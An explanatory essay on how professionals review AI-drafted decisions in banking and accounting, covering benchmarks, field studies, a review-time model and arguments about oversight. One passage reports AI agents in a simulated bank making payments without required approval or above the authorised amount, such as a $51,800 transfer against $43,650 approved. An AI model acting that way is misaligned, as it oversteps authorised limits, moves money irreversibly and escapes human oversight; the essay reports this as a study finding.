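# Human review of consequential AI-drafted decisions in professional finance

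## How an AI-drafted financial decision reaches a human reviewer

Much of the work in a bank, an accounting firm or an advisory practice consists of reading a file and making a decision, such as whether to lend and at what rate, which account a payment belongs in, or whether to investigate an odd transfer. Software has helped with these decisions for decades, most familiarly through credit scores. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now read the whole file and write a decision with reasons. Many firms therefore have an AI system draft the decision and ask a professional to approve, change or reject it before it takes effect.

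That first version is the *AI draft*, whether it consists of a number, a recommendation or twenty pages of text. The professional is the *reviewer*. *Sign-off* is the act by which the reviewer approves a draft and makes it the firm's decision, and an *override* is a final decision by the reviewer that differs from the draft. (Bankers often call the arrangement "human in the loop", but the phrase is loose. Some of the banking leaders in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) mean by it that a person validates the output without overseeing each step the system took to get there.)

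### One mortgage application, from intake to outcome

Suppose a couple in the United States apply for a mortgage. They fill in a standard form covering their jobs, assets and debts, and hand over 60 days of bank statements, which somebody then has to compare with the form. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI mortgage assistants with questions that users had put to a working chatbot. The questions give a fair picture of the job, which includes checking whether the payroll deposits match the employers named on the form, which deposits count as large, and whether a joint account has a holder who is not on the application. The lender also looks at credit bureau data. The bureaus adopted machine learning early (ABA Banking Journal, 2025), so the file may already contain a machine's estimate before the lender's own system starts work. At this stage a reviewer sees raw documents,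 and can correct an entry or ask for another statement.

The system then drafts a recommendation. It reconciles the statements with the form, lists the transactions that need explaining, and compares income with debts. It might recommend a loan of $320,000 at a stated rate, on condition that the couple document a $9,000 deposit. The reviewer is an underwriter, who judges whether a loan meets the lender's rules. She sees the recommendation and, if the system is well built, links from each figure to its source page. She can change the amount, the rate or the conditions, send the file back for more evidence, or refuse the loan. Some of these choices depend on details that aren't settled in any manual. Toles and colleagues mention a monthly payment to a roommate through the payment app Venmo, where the underwriter has to decide whether the payment is rent.

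At sign-off, the reviewer can only approve the draft, override it or pass it to someone more senior. Once the lender has issued the offer and paid out the money, it can no longer reverse the decision cheaply.

The lender learns the outcome much later, and only for some applicants. A speaker in *Agentic slowdown* (2026), by Evident, a research firm that tracks how banks use AI, said of a credit decision taken today that "the verification is five years down the road." If the underwriter approves the couple, the lender eventually learns whether they repaid, but if she refuses them, it usually never learns whether they would have. The lender can therefore identify a *wrong approval*, which is a loan to a borrower who defaults, such as a shop owner who stops paying in the second year. It usually can't identify a *wrong rejection*, which is a refusal of someone who would have repaid, such as a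 nurse whose irregular shifts made her income look unstable.

### What the draft contains, and whether anyone can check it later

A score, the simplest kind of draft, is one number that estimates the chance that a borrower will default. A lender can check its scores by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones over thousands of loans, but not from a single loan, since a 5% risk is compatible with either result. A recommended decision adds the loan's amount, rate and conditions. These are harder to check because the lender sees only how the borrower repays under the terms they got, not how the same borrower would have repaid at a different rate.

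Written analysis is harder to check. The main example is the credit memo, which sets out a business borrower's finances and risks for the people who approve the loan. Forrester's *How AI Is Rearchitecting Lending* describes systems that pull the relevant facts from submitted documents and write the memo from them. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), a study of AI-written banking documents that include annual credit reviews and credit committee papers, describes one way to keep the figures accurate. The text contains a labelled slot for each number, and a program fills the slot from a register that records the formula and the sources. In the study's example, the slot receives 2.99, the borrower's net debt as a multiple of EBITDA (roughly, yearly earnings before interest, tax and write-downs). A reviewer can trace that figure to the annual report but can't test the surrounding argument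 that the borrower is a sound risk in the same way, because a borrower may repay despite a bad analysis. Compliance departments produce similar texts. Evident's *Agentic AI's generation gap* reports on a bank whose 500 relationship managers can have a system draft source-of-wealth memos, which explain how a client came by their money.

A wrong amount in a ledger entry shows up quickly, at the next reconciliation, because the amount has to agree with the invoice and the bank balance. Classifying the entry can require a judgement under accounting rules, such as whether a roof repair is an expense of this year or an addition to the building's value. Only a second opinion, usually an auditor's, tests that judgement.

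Monitoring software raises alerts about transactions that might be fraud or money laundering. An AI system can propose closing an alert as a false alarm and give a written reason. Wrongly closed fraud alerts tend to come to light because the victim complains and the loss is measurable. Forrester credits one lender, BCU Bank, with preventing $5.6 million of losses in nine months of 2025 by detecting forged documents, such as a bank statement that repeats the same balance. No customer complains about money laundering, so a wrongly closed laundering alert may never be discovered.

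Some of these drafts need closer review than others. A decision is *consequential* if an error would lose a lot of money, seriously affect a person, or be hard to undo. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, a test of AI systems in two simulated banks, describes a fee error that leaves a customer $344.20 short, which is annoying but which a real bank could refund the next morning. If the mortgage is wrongly rejected, the lender loses some interest, but the couple can lose the house, which another buyer may own by the time anyone reopens the file. A transfer to a fraudster can become impossible to reverse within minutes. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, asks banks to settle similar questions before they delegate anything: the limits of the delegation, the consequence of errors, and who can intervene.

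### Terms for what can go wrong in review

Reviewers can trust a machine too much or too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. For example, an underwriter approves an application marked "income verified" in the draft, even though the payslip in the file shows half the stated income. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject or discount a machine's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement, as when an adviser drops a forecasting model after one bad quarter even though it has a better record than he does.

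Researchers test how attentive reviewers are by deliberately putting errors in drafts, called *seeded errors*, and counting how many the reviewers notice. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong drafts that a reviewer notices. A reviewer can also make a *false correction*, a change that turns a right draft into a wrong one. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's work on its own, because a reviewer who makes many may be doing harm.

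People may also know things that the system does not. *Hard information*, such as last year's profit, is recorded and easily turned into numbers. *Soft information*, such as a loan officer's impression of an owner's competence after visiting her workshop, is not. International Finance describes a small business with temporary losses caused by supply chain problems. The loss is hard information, but whether the owner has a believable plan for the next six months is largely soft.

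But a reviewer with better information may still not use it for the firm's benefit. An *agency problem* is a conflict between the reviewer's interests and those of the firm or client. For example, a loan officer whose bonus depends on loan volume might approve a doubtful application on the last day of the month. A firm also doesn't have to send every case to a person. *Deferral* is a rule by which the system decides some cases itself and passes on the others. For example, it might approve small loans with very good scores and send the rest to an underwriter.

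### How far finance had moved by late 2026

The most direct figure comes from a survey of 300 banking executives in 31 countries, run in June and July 2026 by FT Longitude, a research company owned by the Financial Times. According to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026), 10% said AI already made autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale in their bank, and 76% expected it to within five years. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, sponsored the research, and I would not rely heavily on the executives' five-year forecasts.

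Some of the 10% may also be scoring models that approve small loans automatically, which lenders used long before language models. Only 18% of the executives reported fully working governance of their AI models, 42% said their bank had no "kill switch" for a model that crosses its limits, and 92% knew of at least one model running outside formal governance. *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026) also describes banks' governance lagging behind their use of AI.

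Public announcements suggest a move towards more *agentic* systems, which use software tools to carry out tasks with several steps. Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026) found that, across 50 large banks, these systems made up 31% of newly announced AI uses in the first quarter of 2026, up from 15% a quarter earlier. The second-quarter edition reports that new uses in commercial banking rose from 8 to 22, with credit operations among the main causes. Only 27% of that quarter's new uses came with any disclosed result.

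Banks' own statements about AI are upbeat, but it is hard to tell from them how many decisions AI has drafted. *Agentflation* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026) cites several from the July 2026 earnings season. Bank of America's chief executive pointed to 114 generative AI tools in use, and Citi said that 90% of its staff used its AI tools. Neither figure shows how many loan decisions AI drafted. *Agentflation* also reports that the gap between how often 15 US banks discussed agents on earnings calls and the share of their announced AI uses that were agentic roughly doubled in a year. Brazil is further along in using AI for credit. Banco Bradesco, for instance, estimates applicants' income from transactions and credit history instead of relying on what they report. Bad-loan rates at Bradesco and its rival Itaú have stayed stable, though Mousavizadeh and Ayles see no proof yet that AI is the reason.

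Other reporting is more sceptical. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise caution about claims of adoption, since banks have neither a clear definition nor a way to measure the return. Armand Angeli of DFCG, a French network of finance chiefs, told Global Finance's *AI In Finance* that there are very few true uses of agentic AI. Banks that do launch such tools tend to keep control of them. Evident's *Why agentic is so hard* found that BNY and Capital One kept people involved at every step, and PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) reports similar restraint at BNY and DBS. Vendors would like banks to move faster. Ni (2026), in *Stop prompting, start delegating*, reports that Anthropic's head of banking told a New York conference that the future lay in agents working autonomously alongside employees.

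PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks that let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their rules. PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) covers a bank whose AI agents do most of the compliance review on government-backed small-business loans, in under an hour instead of eight to ten hours. Specialists interviewed by International Finance say people still give final approval on complex or large loans, and loan officers spend more of their time on borderline cases. The evidence is consistent with a sector where AI drafting is widespread and a minority of banks let AI decide alone.

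### Loan losses: AI does the file work, people set the figure

Loan-loss provisioning shows where banks currently limit AI's role in financial decisions. A bank must set money aside for loans it expects to go bad. American accountants call this sum the allowance for credit losses, and the rule behind it CECL (current expected credit losses). The allowance is a forecast that directly affects reported profit and can be wrong by a large amount.

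Gabe Nachand of the accounting firm Baker Tilly told Lugo (2026), in *Banks are using AI to review loans*, that banks use AI mainly to gather and check information for each loan file. The system refreshes the borrower's credit score, updates the value of the property behind the loan, checks whether that property is for sale and matches terms across documents. It does not typically set the allowance for loan losses. Nachand says the obstacle is explaining the estimate to regulators and auditors, who want to know which factors went into it, how they produced the number and why one loan came out differently from another. A system that can't show how it reached a figure can't meet that requirement. He expects that banks would have to run AI estimates alongside their existing methods for a long time before regulators fully trusted them. Nachand has not seen a bank correct its accounts because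 of bad data tied to an AI loss model, but this offers little reassurance because so few banks let AI make the estimate.

The NewsLink Group (2026) also says that management should choose the methods, forecasts and qualitative adjustments (judgement-based changes for conditions the model misses), while AI can help write the explanation of why the allowance changed. Writing the explanation this way reverses the usual order, because people decide first and the AI then drafts their reasons. The reviewer has to check that the drafted reasons are the ones management acted on.

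The preparatory work can also affect the decision itself. The loss estimate uses the refreshed property value, so an error in that value can change the allowance even though a person formally set it.

### How often leading models get finance work wrong

Several tests from 2026 measure the models from which firms can build such systems. Toles and colleagues' questions cover the intake step of a mortgage. Rupawalla's simulated banks test whether a system can finish a task, including getting permission and posting the transaction. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) sets 21 complete assignments from private equity and investment banking, which take a professional 27.1 hours on average, and grades each against a long list of expert-written criteria. The testing company Vals AI covers analysts' research in *Finance Agent* and long credit agreements in *CorpFin* (2026). It has since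 stopped running *CorpFin* on new models because scores had levelled off.

| Date in 2026 | Test | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Vals AI, analysts' research | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% accuracy |
| 5 November | Hahn and colleagues, deal assignments | GPT-6 Astra | 57.6% of criteria met |
| October | Rupawalla, tasks from a single instruction | GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% of attempts fully correct |
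| October | Rupawalla, tasks with further instructions on the way | Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% of attempts fully correct |
| 12 August | Vals AI, credit agreements | Claude Opus 5 | 73.19% accuracy |
| June | Toles and colleagues, mortgage files | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.8% on F1, a score that penalises both missing and surplus items |

A score of 69% does not mean that 31% of a bank's drafts are wrong, because the bank's own system does narrower work and some of these tests give marks for partly right answers. In Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), the June edition of the research test, the best model scored 57.86% with partial credit, but every model scored below 46% when an answer had to be perfect. The strict score is more useful to a reviewer who signs a whole document. A model's general strength is also a poor guide to its score on these tests. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available,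 scored only 60.75% on the November edition.

The kind of mistake matters as much to a reviewer as the rate. Hahn and colleagues found that models often calculate correctly from the wrong inputs. In a lending task, the models used the wrong earnings subtotal to calculate how much debt a company could carry. Their arithmetic was correct, so a reviewer who rechecked only that would have found no error. In an acquisition task, a different closing date would have lowered the required offer by $1.25 million. The leading models missed this saving in every attempt, although in several they found the clause that let the buyer choose the date.

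In the mortgage test, when Gemini 3.1 Pro had to list transactions of some type, it included at least one that did not belong in 36.7% of the questions and never omitted one that did. A reviewer of such a list would mostly be removing entries. Toles and colleagues also posed each question with a second set of documents, and a mistake on the second set was 10.7 times as likely after a mistake on the first as after a correct answer. Running the same model on a similar file is therefore a weak check.

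In Rupawalla's single-instruction tasks, the models reached an acceptable main decision in 574 attempts but failed to carry out the required actions in 173 of them. Nine other tasks required a simulated employee's approval before certain payments. The models made such payments in 255 attempts and broke the approval rule in 41 of them, in 31 by paying without prior approval and in the rest by paying the wrong amount. In one attempt, the employee had authorised $43,650, but Gemini 4 Argon transferred $51,800 after reading that its revised request was still pending.

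## How expert work changes when AI writes the first draft

An underwriter who writes her own credit memo learns the file as she works. She enters the borrower's figures in a spreadsheet, notices that stock has grown faster than sales, and rings the owner about it. By the time she writes her recommendation, she knows which of her reasons are weak. If an AI system writes the memo, she no longer does most of the data entry, calculation and first drafting. She spends more time tracing figures to their sources, correcting them, and testing arguments she did not write.

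How much time an AI draft saves a reviewer depends on what she has to check. Comparing a ledger entry with its invoice takes seconds. But to test a memo's claim that a building firm's losses are temporary, she has to read the firm's contracts and form her own view of next year's margins, which is most of the work of writing the memo.

### What it costs to check a draft

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) is about scientific papers, but its account of the work of verification also applies to finance. AI systems are good at producing plausible text, and a reader can't tell from its plausibility whether the content is reliable, so she has to reconstruct the argument. The author structures an argument once, but everyone who later wants to verify it has to repeat that reconstruction. A credit memo may go from the underwriter to a credit committee and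 later to an auditor, so an argument that is hard to follow can take up several people's time.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, put numbers on the problem. GDPval is OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, some of them in finance. On its 220 public tasks, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do the work themselves and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. GPT-5, a 2025 model, needed about four and a half minutes per attempt, so it was 90 times as fast as the expert. But the graders preferred its work to a human expert's only 39% of the time. If a reviewer checks every attempt and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the expected time per task is

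4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5% of its comparisons, the same procedure was slower than working alone.

Assuming that reviewers redo flawed drafts from scratch is pessimistic, because they can often repair them. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recalculated the result for the opposite extreme, where repairs take no time, and found that the work would go 3.56 times as fast. A better model can bring a firm closer to that limit but can barely raise it, because the 109 minutes of review remain. More recent data fall in the lower part of the range between these extremes. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared how long experts took on the same 220 tasks with and without AI, including time spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Experts with AI spent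 about 23% less time, making them about 1.3 times as fast.

How long should a reviewer spend on one draft? Lijo answers with a model from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects. Let *q* be the share of drafts that contain an error, and *κ* the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. A reviewer who checks for *V* minutes finds it with probability 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*). A repair takes *R* minutes, and an error that gets through costs somebody *c* minutes later. Each further minute of checking achieves less than the one before, and the reviewer should stop when the next minute costs more than it is likely to save. The best checking time is

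*V* = *κ* ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = *κ*/(*c* − *R*).

If the error rate is below the threshold *q*†, checking doesn't pay at all.

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to clean up if it gets through, so checking is worth the time until the chance of a remaining error falls to about 0.85%. If one draft in ten is wrong, the reviewer should check each draft for about 12 minutes. If one in a hundred is wrong, she should check for less than a minute. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A more accurate system therefore saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the errors that reach the client, unless it is accurate enough that she can stop checking.

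If the reviewer believes that one draft in a hundred is wrong when the true figure is one in ten, she saves about 12 minutes per draft and looks more productive. But 8.5% of her drafts now go out with an error, and after cleanup the firm is 33.5 minutes worse off per draft than if she had known the true rate. Lijo tested this prediction on AI reviewers, not people. A model that was told the drafts had a 3% error rate, when the true rate was 30%, checked about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

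The formula also has an awkward consequence for drafts whose reasoning the reviewer must rebuild. If an error takes an hour to find instead of five minutes, the threshold rises to about 10%. A reviewer who wanted only to minimise total working time would then sign off every draft unread, even with nearly one in ten wrong. For a large loan, a wrong approval costs far more than ten hours' work, so a long check can still be worthwhile. It is the mid-sized decisions, hard to check and only moderately costly to get wrong, that are likely to get a token review. (The exact numbers depend on simplifying assumptions, including at most one important error per draft. The prediction that too much trust makes work faster and worse doesn't depend on how quickly errors come to light.)

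Firms can reduce the work of review by making drafts easier to check. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, ran six kinds of document work from financial services through four AI models and calculated how much of the output a person would still have to inspect. The target was errors in no more than 1% of items. When a model gave only answers, a reviewer would have to inspect all of them, because she could not tell which were doubtful. When it also cited its sources and stated its confidence in each answer, she could inspect the least confident 49% and skip the rest. This met the target in 17 of 20 setups. Having the model check its own work lowered the share to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long as the plain version and met the target in 16 setups.

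No human reviewers took part, and the half of the output that needs checking may well take more than half the time of a full review. The benefit also depends on the task. Every model extracted fields such as fees from fund documents without error, but average accuracy was about 80% when reconciling an account balance with a list of transactions. In summaries of real company filings, the models' stated confidence was almost useless for telling right statements from wrong ones (0.52, where 0.5 is chance). Confidence scores may therefore do little to help the reviewer of a credit memo, who has the most checking to do.

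An error in Ahuja's study shows that reviewing a classification can require checking the underlying facts. The task was to decide whether a client counted as a professional or a retail investor under European rules. One client's figures fell below every threshold, but the answer key listed them as meeting the thresholds. Two models were therefore marked wrong for giving the right answer, while another appeared perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. All the automatic checks passed, and Ahuja found the error only by going back to the case after thinking the result implausible.

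### Accountants who review AI bookkeeping

The most detailed field study of AI-assisted finance professionals covers bookkeeping entries, which are among the easier drafts to check. For *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), Choi and Xie worked with a San Francisco company whose software reads receipts, invoices and bank statements and proposes an account for each transaction. They analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms and surveyed 277 accountants.

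The survey took place in November 2024 and March 2025. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economist's blog post that quotes the paper at length, reports that nine of the accountants worked for the partner firm and almost all the others used its software. They were not a cross-section of the profession. Even so, Resourceful Finance Pro's *AI in Accounting* reports that only 38% had made AI part of their work, up from 23% a year earlier. About 10% used it daily.

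Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week and logged 21% more billable hours than non-users, according to PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?*. CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) adds that the number of unique clients did not differ significantly, so AI users probably dealt with more of their existing clients in any given week.

Choi and Xie found that accountants who used AI extensively spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week, and more on client communication and quality assurance. Several summaries of the study describe this as "8.5% less time" on routine work. For an accountant who spends 12 hours a week on data entry, that would be a reduction of only about one hour.

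Firms whose accountants used AI spread their transactions over 12% more ledger accounts. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, gives the example of a firm recording bonuses, benefits and meals separately instead of putting them all under payroll. An owner can learn more from such a ledger if the entries are in the right accounts, but the number of accounts doesn't measure that. Accountants who used AI also closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. The average accountant took 21.6 days, so those using AI took about 14 days.

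The main weakness of these results is that nobody assigned the accountants to use AI. Choi and Xie's 55% figure, as quoted in CFO Dive, compares accountants who use AI with "non-users". A well-organised practice whose clients send their receipts on time would close its books early with or without AI, and it may also be quicker to try new software. Causation can also run the other way, if accountants turn to AI because they have too many clients.

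Choi and Xie acknowledge the problem. Their first registration, *Generative AI in Financial Reporting* (Choi and Xie, 2024), described the whole study as a randomised controlled trial. By April 2025 they described it as an analysis of the software company's field data, with an added experiment on about 300 accountants. One reason they gave for the experiment was that the accounting firms had themselves chosen to use AI. In a pilot, accountants randomly assigned AI help categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. This makes the direction of the field results more credible, but it doesn't confirm their size, because sorting test transactions is a much narrower job than closing a company's books.

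The software attaches a confidence score to each account it proposes. Experienced accountants tended to step in when the score was low. Less experienced ones more often accepted the proposal even when the software had marked it as uncertain, though quotations in CFO Dive show that some made too little use of good suggestions. Both habits reduced what they gained from the system. Experience also affected which tasks accountants used AI for. An increase of one standard deviation in experience went with 6% more use of AI for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals, which are entries for income or costs that fall in a different period from the payment. For example, an accountant who books December's electricity before the bill arrives has to estimate the amount.

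Seniors differ from juniors here only in degree. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants in general still tended to follow the software on uncertain transactions when it suggested diverging categories. A senior who changes a low-confidence entry has at least looked at it, but the change may be wrong. To show how often such changes were improvements, the field data would need an independently established correct answer for each entry.

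### Richer research reports, less accurate forecasts

Equity analysts at brokerage firms write reports on listed companies and forecast their earnings. These forecasts can be checked within months, when the companies publish the actual figures. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) used this comparison to study what happened when AI gave analysts more material to work with.

In December 2023 the data company FactSet added Mercury, a generative AI platform, to its service at no extra cost to subscribers. Analysts could ask it for data in plain language and have it produce charts and presentation pages. Xue and colleagues collected analysts' reports from January 2022 to October 2024 and matched them with earnings forecasts. This gave them 46,853 pairs of a report and a company it covered, from 413 analyst teams at 21 brokers. They compared how reports that cited FactSet changed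 after the launch with how other reports changed. They controlled for lasting differences between analysts and for anything that affected a company or a broker in a given year.

After the launch, reports that cited FactSet drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more methods of analysis, relative to the other reports. They were also more likely to appear within three days of a company's earnings announcement. But their forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate compared with those of other analysts covering the same company. Investors also responded less, with extra trading around the reports lower by about a fifth of its usual level.

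Xue and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to limited attention. Mercury made material easy to find, but the analyst still had to verify it, decide what mattered and combine it into one number. The reports contained more conflicting evidence than before, and those with more conflict had less accurate forecasts. The loss was concentrated among analysts with heavy workloads, such as those who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. Analysts with lighter workloads showed little or no loss.

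The positive and negative signals in the reports predicted later earnings as well as they had before, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that the AI supplied bad information. Xue and colleagues also trained a standard machine-learning model to forecast earnings from the contents of the reports, the companies' accounts and other analysts' recent forecasts. Its accuracy did not fall for the reports that cited FactSet after the launch. This second test is only weak evidence, because the accounts and the other analysts' forecasts may have given the model nearly everything it needed, in which case poor material in the reports would hardly have affected it. The pattern among busy analysts is better evidence for the attention explanation.

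Xue and colleagues also could not see whether a report's author had used Mercury, only whether the report cited FactSet. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50% over the period, so the later group may include a different sort of report. But reports citing the rival services Bloomberg, Refinitiv and Capital IQ showed no such changes, so a general industry trend is unlikely to be the cause.

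Earlier research on Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT suggested that AI makes analysts' forecasts more accurate. Xue and colleagues think both results can be true, because a general chatbot mainly does routine chores, while Mercury also gave analysts more to read. A bank that installs a system to write credit memos could get either effect. An underwriter is in much the same position as the busy analysts if the memos are twice as long as the ones she used to write and she has as many files to finish each week as before.

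### Where the saved time goes

Choi and Xie's time-use figures partly support the claim, often made by employers and software companies, that AI moves professionals from routine tasks to work that needs judgement. The accountants did less data entry and spent more time with clients and on quality assurance. But time with a client may be spent advising on a tax problem or asking for a missing receipt, and quality assurance may include checking the AI's output. One accountant in the survey said that AI reduced routine work but also needed "constant review and validation". Murray reports that the tools had barely affected audit, tax strategy and valuation, where judgement matters most.

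Employment at audit offices rose by 4.3% on average when they adopted AI, according to *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* (2025). An early version of the study won a prize in 2021, so the offices were using older kinds of AI than the systems that now write drafts. The rise in headcount also doesn't show whether the new staff exercise judgement or check output.

Most other figures are self-reported by firms. In a survey of tax firms reported by CFOtech, 84% said AI saved time, though the survey answers were not checked against timesheets. Half said they used the time to provide faster service, 47% mentioned better work-life balance for staff and 46% mentioned higher-quality advice.

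Some reported time savings are hard to reconcile with the figures published alongside them. TechRadar's *AI tools are proving to be a massive help for financial firms* reports that finance workers save around 19 hours a week, more than five times Choi and Xie's figure. It also reports that people used AI for around three hours a day and finished tasks about 31% faster. The figures match those in *Accounting sector profits surge with AI adoption*, a press release from Xero, which sells accounting software. The release gives average daily use as two hours and 53 minutes, or a little over 14 hours across five days. A 31% gain over those hours would save between four and seven hours a week, depending on how one reads "faster", before subtracting any time for checking.

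Thomson Reuters' *Actionable insights for tax and audit firm leaders*, which draws on a 2026 survey, describes a strategy that firms may choose, in which they use AI for routine work so that their people can concentrate on complex advice. Of the tax and audit professionals surveyed, 81% used AI regularly, but about a third said their firm had not yet significantly changed its commercial model.

The 2026 research provides less evidence on the reviewers' own workload, and none of it timed underwriters or accountants as they checked real files. Ahuja calculated the share of output that needs checking, and the hours in Zeinali and colleagues' comparison combine checking with prompting and correction. Banks tend to publish the time that AI saves on the draft, as First Internet Bank did for its compliance reviews, but the value of that saving depends on how long an employee then spends on the result.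 Even a firm that measured its checking time would miss some of it. In the Thomson Reuters survey, 35% of tax and audit professionals said they used AI tools that their firm had not authorised, and the firm has no record of what those tools produced or whether anyone checked it.

Early findings from the University of Manchester suggest that AI may also take over some of the judgement. *Helping accountants use generative AI responsibly and effectively* describes how an AI-written summary saves reading time but can leave out important context. An accountant who reads only the summary of a client's contracts is relying on the system's selection of which clauses matter.

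## Three views of what human review is worth

An accountant who signs off a file after reading only an AI summary has, formally, reviewed it. Regulators, legal scholars and economists disagree about what such a review is worth. Some want a person to decide every consequential case, which can be called *universal review*. Others think that checking cases one by one achieves little, and would require the institution to justify the system before using it. Ben Green of the University of Michigan calls this *institutional oversight*. Supporters of *selective review* would have people handle the decisions where they are likely to help and leave the rest to the AI. Much of the argument began with courts and welfare offices, but most of it also applies to banks.

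### A person should decide every consequential case

Lenders often have soft information about a borrower. A wholesaler that supplies a shop on credit may hear that the owner has lost her biggest customer months before she pays a bill late. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, explain that models lack such knowledge because the lender has to work to get it, and often only the lender and the borrower have it. In their experiment, lenders with more freedom to depart from a model's credit limits did better on average. *Machine + Man* also notes that a model usually predicts one outcome, such as late payment, whereas a lender may accept some extra risk to win future orders.

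Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, describe a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend a decision, and a loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour. The officer can ask what a lawsuit is about, or whether relatives would help with the repayments. The company let the AI decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It brought loan officers back because the AI was rejecting so many applicants under a cap on interest rates that the rejections held back the company's growth.

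People may also recognise a case that doesn't fit the pattern. A rule learned from past borrowers can fail for someone unlike them, such as an engineer who has just arrived from abroad and has no local credit history. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that a decision-maker may harm someone by applying such a rule only after taking due care to check that it fits that person. The greater the possible harm, the more confident the decision-maker must be that it does. A lender could violate this right even if nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid, because the test is how much care the lender took. But the duty applies equally to a machine and to a person who uses one, so it supports universal human review only if people are better than machines at spotting exceptions.

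Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells a case that seems to support this, although he rejects universal review. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one person looked into the result.

Some people who hold this view think prediction is the wrong model for decisions about people. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) dispute the common argument that human judgement is so flawed that a machine must be an improvement. They say that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. France's data protection authority, CNIL (2024), similarly considers algorithms inadequate where a decision depends on ethics, social context and long-term consequences as well as likelihoods, and gives the justice system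 as an example. A comparable decision in banking might be whether to give a recently widowed customer three more months to catch up on her mortgage.

Finally, an applicant can argue with a person. He can ask the underwriter for her reasons and offer facts of his own, and the bank can discipline her if her reasons are bad. Many legislators want a person in this role. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. Green found that such policies appeal to human rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that oversight protects either.

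All of this assumes that the reviewer will use her own judgement, which is the assumption most open to challenge. An underwriter with 40 drafts to clear by Friday evening may simply approve them. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added less value during the busiest hours and when they had approval targets.

Supporters reply that a rubber stamp doesn't count as review. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) quotes European guidelines under which a firm can't escape the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the machine's output without influencing the result, the decision is still automated. According to Green, policies that ask for meaningful input call for a reviewer who has the authority to disagree, understands how the system works and considers all the relevant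 information. Baldini (2025), in *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, a doctoral project on discrimination, accepts that oversight can become rubber-stamping. He proposes training reviewers about bias, telling them when to intervene and giving them better explanations of the system's output. But supporters are describing what reviewers could do with enough support, and Baldini only hypothesizes that his measures would help.

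### Case-by-case review lends approval to flawed systems

Green thinks that even well-supported reviewers will mostly fail. He writes about government but notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere. He cites experimental evidence and a structural reason taken from Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". A bank, for example, adopts a model because it predicts loan defaults better than the bank's underwriters, then asks those underwriters to find the model's mistakes. Green argues that judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one's own.

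He also finds the aims of oversight contradictory, because institutions adopt algorithms for consistency and then add people for flexibility. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that can't change any. A bank would have the same difficulty if it told its regulator that underwriters decide independently of the AI draft and told its shareholders that the drafts had made its lending more profitable.

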